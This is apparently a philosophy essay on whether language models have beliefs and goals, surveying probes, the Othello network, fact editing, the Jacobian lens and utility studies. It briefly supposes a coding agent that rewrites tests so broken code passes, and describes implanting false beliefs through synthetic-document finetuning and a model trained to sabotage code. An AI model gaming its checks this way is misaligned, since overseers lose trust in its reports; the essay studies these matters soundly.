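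The first two doubts are weaker than the third. A clerk who files papers at her manager's request still wants to file them. People with severe amnesia still have beliefs, and some agents now keep notes between sessions. But if an agent's goals change with slight changes in an instruction's wording, attributing a goal to it won't help predict what it does next.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. One of their two replies is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own attitudes, so a conversation about chess and a conversation about poetry need not share a goal. This reply is close to the idea that the believer is a virtual instance, but it doesn't help if the agent is unstable within a single conversation.

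The other reply is that the answers vary because the model is pursuing one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that some of the answers do not express what it believes. This could explain almost any answer after the fact. To test it, someone would have to predict which answers will please which users, then check whether the model's answers change with the users' wishes when the evidence stays the same.

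Appealing to inner states does not necessarily avoid the problem, although Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle because developers have complete access to a model's interior. A representation is a belief only if it plays the right role in guiding what the system does. If it guides the outputs under one wording and has no effect under another, the representationalist also has to explain the instability.

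The philosopher Grace Helton holds that someone believes a thing only if they are able to give it up when faced with strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so whatever they store may seem to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations change when evidence appears in the context. On this view, a model could have active beliefs even if what its weights store does not count as belief. For instance, if an agent judges that a report is gone and then sees it in a new listing, it can pass Helton's test by dropping that judgement, without any change to its weights.

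### The case for starting with behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that complete access to a model's internals will help as much as Goldstein and Levinstein expect. Researchers who look for beliefs inside models usually list the features a belief should have and check whether some internal state has them. The state should be accurate, fit with other such states, work the same way across topics, and help produce the output.

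Friedman and Duede object that a state could have all four features without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, whatever she believes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas what we accept also depends on what is at stake. Someone could test which of the two a coding agent has by keeping its evidence about a file the same and making a mistake more harmful. If the agent then stops treating the file as deleted, it may only have accepted that the file was gone.

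Friedman and Duede find a similar difficulty with intentions. In one study of how a model writes rhyming couplets, an alternative rhyme kept influencing the line after the model had settled on another. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this to suggest that the model was not committed to its choice in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind while carrying out their first. A traveller may choose a road that passes a second station in case she misses the train at the first, but she still intends to catch the train at the first. They think nobody can correctly interpret such an influence inside a model without observing how the model behaves when plans go wrong.

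Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers first vary a language model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and retained text, then use the resulting behaviour to decide what to look for inside the model. They support this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in the electric field around their bodies. Researchers first studied how the fish responded to signals applied to the whole body. Observing the fish hunt showed that prey produce much narrower signals, and experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

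This is good advice about collecting evidence, but it doesn't show that inner facts are irrelevant to what a model believes. Researchers could measure an inner state while varying the stakes, and a state that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would be a better candidate for belief. Friedman and Duede accept that work on the interior can be valuable. They also set aside whether models have mental states at all, because they think questions about trust and safety can often be answered without settling it. If two programs behaved alike in every setting, they would pass the same tests, so we couldn't use this method to determine whether they had the same beliefs.

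### Libraries, librarians and borrowed words

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask in a 2024 paper whether language models are more like librarians or like libraries, which contain a great deal of information but believe none of it. They call the library view bibliotechnism. It holds that models are cultural technologies that pass on what people have written without contributing attitudes of their own. This view works well for words like "Paris", which a model inherits from people's earlier uses.

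Models also seem to use names for new things, which is a difficulty for the library view. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will call a failing test "Gremlin" and then keeps using that name. No earlier text used "Gremlin" for this test, so the model cannot have inherited that use. If the model is like a librarian, its own intentions could explain what the name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald observe that an interpretivist can credit a model with such intentions if they explain its behaviour well, without claiming that it is conscious or intelligent. Goldstein and Levinstein say that some of a model's outputs may be meaningful only if it is a genuine speaker. A defender of the library view could answer that the user gives "Gremlin" its reference by reading it as a name. That answer is harder to maintain when one program introduces the name and another picks it up, with no reader involved.

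DeVita objects that interpretivism grants intentions too easily. We can make sense of Deep Blue's moves by saying it knows how to play chess, and of a robot vacuum cleaner's by saying it wants a clean flat, but neither description has to reflect what happens inside the machine. DeVita also thinks words like "know" and "want" suggest the psychology of living things, which makes them misleading even when they lead to correct predictions. Talking of quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers does, avoids this suggestion, but DeVita finds the resulting explanations hollow.

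DeVita replaces the loaded words with neutral diagrams called cognitive graphs, each of which connects a query, a store of information and an output. The graph for knowledge returns a single true answer, the one for belief adds an estimate of certainty, and the one for desire ranks the possible outputs by some goal. These graphs don't exclude lookup tables, since Block's machine also takes a query, consults a store and returns an output. To exclude it, DeVita would have to say more about how the system uses the store, which is what representationalists and interpretivists disagree about.

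An interpretivist can also deny that "believe" refers to any particular kind of inner state. People explained one another's actions by beliefs long before anybody knew about neurons. If belief is a shallow concept, as Shevlin suggests in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, differences between chips and neurons are no objection to applying it to language models. Shevlin also proposes that a system can have beliefs to different degrees and in several respects, so a vacuum cleaner, a language model and a person could all have something belief-like without having it equally. He leaves open what gives a state its content, so someone with a demanding theory of content could still hold that a model has no beliefs to any degree.

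### Replacing a model with an exact copy

Developers often train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Real copies are only approximate, but suppose one matched the original in every context, and a company switched its coding agent to the copy. The agent would produce the same commands and reports as it would have with the original. Would it still have the same beliefs and desires?

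| Position | What it predicts for the copy |
|---|---|
| Interpretivism based on behaviour alone | It has the same attitudes as the original, whatever its interior is like |
| Davidson | It has the same attitudes if its history connects it to the same things, though its contact with them came through the original |
| Dennett | It has the same attitudes, since the same predictions succeed |
| Lewis | Its attitudes may differ, depending on what its inner states do |
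| Chalmers | It has the same quasi-beliefs, but its other attitudes may differ because its computation does |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | It has the same attitudes on their interpretivist approach; on their representationalist one, someone has to look inside |
| Friedman and Duede | It gives the same answers to practical questions about trust and control, whether or not either model has beliefs |
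| Lederman and Mahowald | It is as much a librarian as the original, if interpretivism is right |
| DeVita | Matching outputs do not justify calling its states beliefs; its cognitive graph may or may not be the same |
| Shevlin | Belief and desire probably carry over, but deeper concepts may not |

A representationalist has more reason to credit the small copy with beliefs than Block's table. The copy has a billion 16-bit weights, or 16 billion bits, so it can't store a separate row for each of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts. It must treat enormous numbers of contexts alike, and whatever it uses to do this is a candidate for a representation. But it may not group contexts as the original does. The original might track whether a report is still in its folder with a single state, which it uses when responding to an error code, a listing or a user's complaint, while the copy might have three separate mechanisms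 that happen to lead to the same commands.

If the models differ in this way, a match in every context still leaves some behaviour untested. Suppose developers train both models further on examples showing that a listing is out of date and that the report it shows is gone. In the original, this training might adjust the single state and so also change how the model responds to error codes and complaints, while in the copy it might change only the response to listings. The two models would then behave differently after the same training, so interpretivists who count a disposition to learn as part of behaviour could say that the models had different attitudes all along.

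The same test gives interpretivists a reason to deny beliefs to Block's table. Correcting one row doesn't change any other, so learning in one context that the report is gone would never change what the table does in the next. But this reason creates a problem for anyone who wants attitudes to depend only on f. Two models can define the same f and still learn differently, because how a model learns also depends on how its weights produce f.

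## What do measurements inside models show about belief?

Researchers can directly investigate whether two models with the same outputs work differently inside, because the software that runs a network can save or overwrite any activation. Much of this work uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract a particular piece of information from a model's activations.

### How a probe works

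Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers which statements are true. She collects several hundred statements whose truth she knows, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and runs each one through the model. From one layer she saves the activations at the last token, a list x of several thousand numbers. The probe receives x but not the statement. A linear probe computes

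P(true | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where w · x multiplies each number in x by a matching number in w and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low ones to the false. The model's own weights stay as they were. The list w then marks a direction in the space of activations along which the two groups separate. Finally, the researcher tries the probe on statements that she kept out of its training. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether somebody believes the claim she is considering.

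A probe's good score shows that the activations carry information about truth, or about something correlated with truth in the tested statements, but not that the model uses that information. The activations also preserve much of the input, so a powerful probe might compute the answer itself. One control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does. A stronger test is to alter the activations until the probe's reading changes, let the computation continue, and check whether the output changes in the way the new reading implies.

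### A network that plays Othello

In the best-known early example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only the name of the square chosen at each move, without the rules or any view of the board.

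The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Top prediction is an illegal move | Error of linear probe (best layer) | Error of nonlinear probe (best layer) |
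|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe can beat guessing even on the network with random weights, because some information about the moves survives even random processing. The drop in the probe's error rate from 25.4% on that network to 1.7% on the trained one still needs explaining. Memorizing particular games can't explain why the trained network predicts legal moves. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games it had not seen.

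For the intervention, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different state for it. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour using information about earlier moves that the edit had not changed, so they repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training contained no such boards, so the network was using its record of the board to work out the moves rather than recalling what usually follows those positions.

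The first linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify squares as "black", "white" or "empty". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board if the categories are instead "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the standpoint of whoever moves next. Adding simple vectors along these directions was enough to control the network's moves. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information, since the model may represent it in categories the probe wasn't trained to detect.

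Later studies extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision. *MetaOthello* (2026) cites similar findings for networks that play chess, but it also describes a wider, still open dispute over whether such models learn how the world works or only surface statistics.

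Othello is an easy case for two reasons. The moves determine the board completely, so researchers always know the right answer when they train a probe. The network also uses the board only to find legal moves, so there is no need to ask whether it believes that a square is black, wants it to be black, or is only supposing that it is. With a chatbot, an observer often doesn't know what the model takes to be true or what it is doing with the information.

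### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein want to find a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. Paying a person according to the accuracy of her forecasts gives her a reason to report her real degree of belief, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

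The accuracy condition requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. If a model has beliefs, their truth should help to explain why it performs so well. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored highly by this standard, but the statements they used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned a feature that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negative ones.

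Coherence requires the readings to fit together. The reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change when the two halves swap places, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. An investigator can check this without knowing whether the statement is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must still sum to 1. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes using coherence instead of labelled answers. These probes also failed when the wording of negated sentences changed. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that truth is not the only property with the required pattern, since "most Westerners believe this" comes close to having it.

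A state is uniform if the same method reads it in every subject area. Some evidence suggests that language models lack uniform states of this kind. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a model's activations separating true from false statements about cities was different for affirmative and negated versions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this evidence as weak, because whether a state looks uniform depends on how it is measured. For example, a model's representation of the Othello board looked irregular until researchers chose the right categories.

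The remaining condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. The Othello network meets a simple version of this condition, since changing its record of the board changes its moves in the expected way. In a similar test for truth, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. But a belief should affect more than answers to true-or-false questions, and most of its other effects are hard to predict. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, yet they would say quite different things.

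### Changing a single fact

Researchers can also change a model's weights, rather than its activations during one run, and see whether it acquires a new belief. Chalmers describes the best-known attempt, by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original values one layer at a time. Restoring certain middle layers did the most to bring "Paris" back, apart from the last layers, where the answer is about to appear. This suggested that the model retrieves the fact in those middle layers. When they retrained that part of the network to produce "Rome", the model said that the tower is in Rome and advised a traveller who wanted to see it to fly there.

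After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model gives travel advice that fits the new location, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem tied to particular words, since "cheese" and "fromage" behave as separate items. If, as Davidson held, a belief gets its content from its relations to other beliefs, an edit that works in only one direction and one language has changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower stands.

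Newer editing techniques have not solved this problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit, which they consider one of the best available. To implant a claim with several parts, they split it into single-sentence facts and edited each one into the model. The method did badly on almost all their tests, and often implanted one consequence of the claim without the rest.

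### Training a model on documents from a false world

Slocum and colleagues compared this kind of editing with two other ways of getting a model to accept a falsehood. The first was a persuasive instruction; they had another model write twenty for each claim and used the one that worked best. The second, synthetic document finetuning, began with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that took the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

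They measured what they call belief depth in three ways, across 24 false claims. The first measure tested how widely a model applied a claim, using tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second measure tested how firmly the model held the claim. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and ambiguous answers did not count. The third measure used probes.

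Both the instruction and the synthetic documents affected the indirect tasks, though the most absurd claims had less influence on practical tasks. When challenged, models that had only an instruction often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent to accept it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, with up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking before the answer, no way of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the implanted claims. In one case the model cited 350°F as the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

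How well the documents worked depended on what the claim had to displace.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge, after training on documents | Could a specially trained probe tell the claims from true ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No, in every case |
| False but conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | No for three of five |
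| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The last column reports the harder of two probe tests. In the easier one, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that they also worked on other sets of simple statements. When applied to the implanted claims, these probes usually classed the false claim as true and the original fact as false. For the harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. They included the implanted true claims so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which material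 was recent. Even so, a probe's success in picking out the false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

The ordinary truth probes gave the same result for models that had only received an instruction, although those models dropped the claim when challenged. So the probes used in 2025 did not measure what a model would stand by. They may have measured what the model was treating as true for the moment, which would be closer to a lawyer's working assumption that her client is innocent than to a belief. The 2026 work by Sturgeon and colleagues complicates this interpretation, because models that played historical figures kept much the same internal representations of truth. Presenting a falsehood as information may affect a model differently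 from assigning it a role.

The tests of firmness are also open to dispute. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of depth, but Helton's test requires a believer to yield to strong evidence. A model that keeps defending 450°F against good arguments does well by Slocum's standard and badly by Helton's. To separate firmness from failure to respond to evidence, researchers would have to compare how the model responds to sound evidence with how it responds to mere insistence.

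For some claims, the results don't support a simple attribution of belief. The model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that asserted the law, it correctly identified the law as false. If the model believed that gravity follows an inverse cube law, we would expect the first response but not the second. Saying that it half believes the law, or believes it in some contexts, summarises this pattern without explaining it.

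These experiments also bear on where a belief is located. An instruction changes only the context, while training on documents changes the weights. The claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into the weights were more durable than those given in instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training a model to accept as true whatever facts its instructions list, using 200 to 500 synthetic documents per fact. This worked better than instructing an unmodified model, but the claims did not survive several turns of push-back, whereas they did in models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

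### Reading an active judgement

Implanted claims are candidates for standing beliefs. Active judgements, such as the success run's conclusion that the report is gone, last only as long as the activations behind them. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way to look for active judgements. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a given set of activations disposes the model to say, immediately or later.

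The method starts from the effect of a small change. If h is the list of activations at some layer, nudging h shifts the activations at the final layer. The researchers measured this effect across a thousand texts and averaged it into a table of numbers J. They then computed

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the network's own table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention something from whatever the model is about to say in one particular text. Unlike a truth probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, and nobody has to decide beforehand which word to look for.

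Some of the words the lens shows appear in neither the input nor the output. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Interventions suggest that the model uses such states. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" before Claude answers, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Representationalists ask for this kind of evidence, in which a single state serves several purposes.

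In a larger test, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it. When they swapped the lens pattern for that item with the pattern for a randomly chosen one, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split the model's whole activation pattern for each concept into two parts. The part that a few lens patterns could account for made up only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest succeeded in 5%. So a probe might accurately read a concept from activations that contribute almost nothing to what the model reports.

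In another test, Claude was given a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It is unclear whether this run judges that the passage is in French, since its answers fit that attribution and its writing doesn't. The judgement could govern answers and reasoning while the writing is a skill that works without it, much as people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. The run could also be described as having two conflicting representations and no single judgement. Both accounts fit the same measurements, and the choice between them depends on how much of a system's behaviour a judgement has to guide.

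Questioning a model to find out what it is judging may also produce the state that the investigator then measures. When Claude had to say when the events in a text took place, the word "past" appeared in the lens as Claude read. When Claude only had to continue the text, the word did not appear, though Claude still chose the right tense. The model used the information in both tasks, but only the question about time put it in a form the model was ready to report.

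The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It also gives words rather than propositions, so "spider" could be part of the judgement that the animal is a spider or of the question whether it is one.

### What a log of attitudes would need

This last limit matters for Chalmers's thought logger, which would keep a running list of a system's attitudes. Chalmers accepts that a complete list is impossible, because anyone who believes p is arguably disposed to believe "p or q" for every q. Logging only the active attitudes, or the most important ones, would be more manageable. He would also like the logger to record which attitudes were the reasons for others and which mechanisms were responsible for each.

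No present method comes close to giving a full record of a model's beliefs, partly because most methods detect only what researchers thought to look for. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition. In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to recognise names, another to recognise countries, and a third to detect which name the model had connected with which country. Together these could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each. But the researchers still had to choose the categories, so the method could miss an agent's most important thought if it fell outside them.

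Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large stock, produce a more open-ended list. In 2024 researchers used one with 34 million features, around 100 of them active at a time, on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the features seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Most of these features stand for concepts, so a log based on them could show that "report" and "deleted" were active without showing whether the model had connected them.

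Models that reason in writing already produce whole sentences, with phrases such as "my goal is" and "it is likely that". Chalmers points to evidence from 2023 that this written reasoning is often wrong about why a model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out much of what influenced the answer.

The other obstacle is telling beliefs from goals. To train a truth probe, researchers take statements they know to be true and assume that the model believes most of them. They have no such list of what a model wants. They can use its choices as labels, as Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did with their preference probes, but a choice reflects what an agent believes about its options as well as what it wants. The same problem arises with the Jacobian lens. The word "fake" appeared when Claude was reading a staged scenario, where it looks like a judgement about the scenario. It also appeared at the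 start of answers by a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, where they took it as a sign of deceptive intent.

Interventions might help distinguish beliefs from goals. Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active whenever deletion of a report is at issue, and add it to a coding agent's activations while the report is still in the folder. If the pattern encodes a belief that the report has been deleted, the agent should tell the user that the report is gone and send no delete command. A new folder listing that shows the report should then weaken the pattern. If the pattern encodes a goal of deleting the report, the agent should try to delete it, and try again when the listing shows it is still there. The test would be harder to apply to an agent that is only imagining the deletion, or that has a reason to hide its goal.

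### Measurements need a theory of attitudes

These proposals for telling a belief from a goal all rely on assumptions about what beliefs and goals do, and those assumptions do not come from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this about their accuracy condition, which they connect with the principle of charity. A researcher who labels her training data "true" and "false", and takes the probe's output as the model's opinion, has already assumed that the model is right about most of that data. Under Lewis's version of charity, she would instead ask what the model ought to believe on its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein reject that standard for practical reasons, since it is much harder to say what someone who had read most of the internet should reasonably believe than what is true.

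Chalmers calls the missing theory psychosemantics. It would state the conditions under which a physical or computational state is an attitude with a particular content. Probes rely on the information a state carries, and interventions rely on how the system uses it. Most existing theories combine the two. Information works well for perception, where a state may vary with the presence of an edge or a cat, but use works better for concepts such as democracy. Two laboratories with identical records of a run could therefore produce different logs if one gave more weight to information and the other to use, and more recordings of the same run would not settle their disagreement.

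Their disagreement doesn't show that the computation leaves the attitudes unfixed, since supervenience never promised a way of deriving them. In fact, no instrument of this kind could provide evidence against supervenience. A probe's reading is a function of the activations:

reading = r(activations)

A probe will always give the same reading for two runs with the same activations, whatever the runs believe, so this agreement is not evidence for supervenience. If externalists are right that a trained weights file and an identical one produced by chance differ in content, no probe will detect the difference. Anyone who claimed that two runs with the same computation, history and surroundings had different beliefs would have to defend the claim on grounds other than measurements of the runs.

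## How should attributions to models change with new evidence?

Anyone who infers a goal from a model's activations or behaviour has to assume something about what goals do. An observer who states these assumptions as probabilities can work out how far each new piece of evidence should change her mind.

### An agent that edits the tests

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent rewrites the program's tests so that the broken code passes. She considers two aims that the agent might have: to help its user (H), or to get a high score on whatever checks its work (S). Before this happened, she gave H a probability of 0.8 and S a probability of 0.2. She thinks that an agent with aim H would cheat like this on 5% of such tasks, and an agent with aim S on 60%. Bayes' rule then gives

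P(S | cheats) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

She then rereads her instructions and finds that she wrote "do whatever it takes to get the tests to pass", which an agent trying to help could take as permission to edit them. For instructions like these, she raises the probability that a helpful agent would edit the tests from 0.05 to 0.5, and leaves the other figure at 0.6:

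P(H | cheats, ambiguous instructions) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.52 ≈ 0.77

The cheating is a rebutting defeater for "the agent aims to help" because it is evidence for a rival aim. The ambiguity is an undercutting defeater because it makes the cheating much weaker evidence for aim S. An agent with aim S is twelve times as likely to cheat as an agent with aim H when the instructions are clear, but only 1.2 times as likely when they are ambiguous. The ambiguity is not itself evidence that the agent wants to help, since the engineer would have written the same sentence to either kind of agent. If both kinds had been equally likely to cheat under the ambiguous instructions, her estimate would have returned to 0.8.

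Further evidence can reverse the verdict again. If the agent edits the tests on another task, where the instructions are clear, the factor of twelve applies and the probability of S rises to 0.78. She would learn much less from running the original task another hundred times, because every run depends on how the agent reads the same ambiguous sentence.

The engineer arrived at 0.05 and 0.6 by asking what an agent with each aim would sensibly do, so these figures rely on the principle of charity. They give no reason to reject Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse interpretation, on which the agent wants the opposite and always chooses badly. That interpretation predicts the same actions as the ordinary one, so no behaviour can change the odds between them, which depend only on the starting probabilities.

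### Two ways to explain a mind away

The engineer left out the possibility that the agent has no aims and looks purposeful for some other reason. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two strategies for arguing more generally that language models lack mental states. They start from the view that if a pen-pal wrote sensible letters for a lifetime, we would conclude, even without seeing a body, that the pen-pal had a mind. They think it would be arbitrary to treat a machine differently unless some evidence defeated that conclusion.

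Someone using the robustness strategy tries to show that a model's success does not carry over to similar tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such a model to a student who does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in anyone else's. Perhaps the tutor reuses his questions and the student has memorised the answers.

A failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure better. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to the letters, so this failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Other failures resemble human ones. Models have given the usual answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon is the injured boy's mother, even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother is dead. Similarly, people who know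 that the Ark was Noah's often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it, but nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason.

The strategy also needs a standard for what counts as a similar task. If an examiner changes only the names in a familiar puzzle, a model may still answer correctly from memory, but if she changes much more, it may fail only because the new puzzle is harder. She also has to decide which features of human performance are part of the ability itself. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether a system without this reaction could have beliefs.

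The etiological strategy appeals to causes, such as how developers trained a model or what mechanism produces its outputs. In one version, these causes make mental states superfluous because next-token prediction already explains a model's apparent assertions without beliefs behind them. In another, the causes rule out mental states. Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that communicative intent cannot lie behind a model's text because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

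A superfluity argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without mental states is better. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a logic exercise, so a model trained to predict text may have learned some logic. They also find "it predicts the next token" uninformative, because it fits every possible output and so doesn't help predict which tasks the model will manage. By contrast, if the model can work out what other people believe, we should expect it to succeed on a range of new stories about people with false beliefs.

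To argue that models lack a mental state, a critic has to show that they lack some history or ability and that the mental state requires it. Both claims can be disputed, since training on human ratings may well lead a model to represent what people intend, and cognitive scientists still disagree about what most mental states require.

In the engineer's terms, an argument that a mental state is superfluous must show that the behaviour was about as likely without the state as with it. Pointing out that a model multiplies matrices cannot show this, because the model does so whether or not it has beliefs. Finding the test question and its answer in the training text can show it, because a model with no understanding of the subject would then probably succeed too. Both strategies can therefore produce defeaters, whose strength depends on the case, but neither settles the matter for all mental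 states at once.

We should give the default less weight for a chatbot than for a pen-pal. Developers train chatbots on human conversation and reward the answers that people like, so we should expect sensible letters from them under many hypotheses. Grzankowski and colleagues accept a similar point about models' reports of conscious experience. About belief and desire, they claim only that attributions are legitimate if the model meets the conditions of some plausible and undemanding account of those states.

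### Are a model's choices evidence of its goals?

The question of robustness arises for goals too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claimed that language models have coherent systems of values. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, pooled the answers, and looked for utilities that would predict the choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

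P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, rises from 0 to 1 as the difference in utility grows.

If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Utilities fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

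Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this last result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

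This result weakens the inference from forced choices to preferences. A shopper who has to pick one of two identical tins may always take the one on the right without wanting it more. But a ranking by nationality still needs an explanation, even if it is only a habit for breaking ties. The neutral answers are also ambiguous, because a model trained to call all lives equal might choose "no preference" whatever guided its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Khan and colleagues tested only this finding, on one model, so their case study does not refute the broader evidence of coherence.

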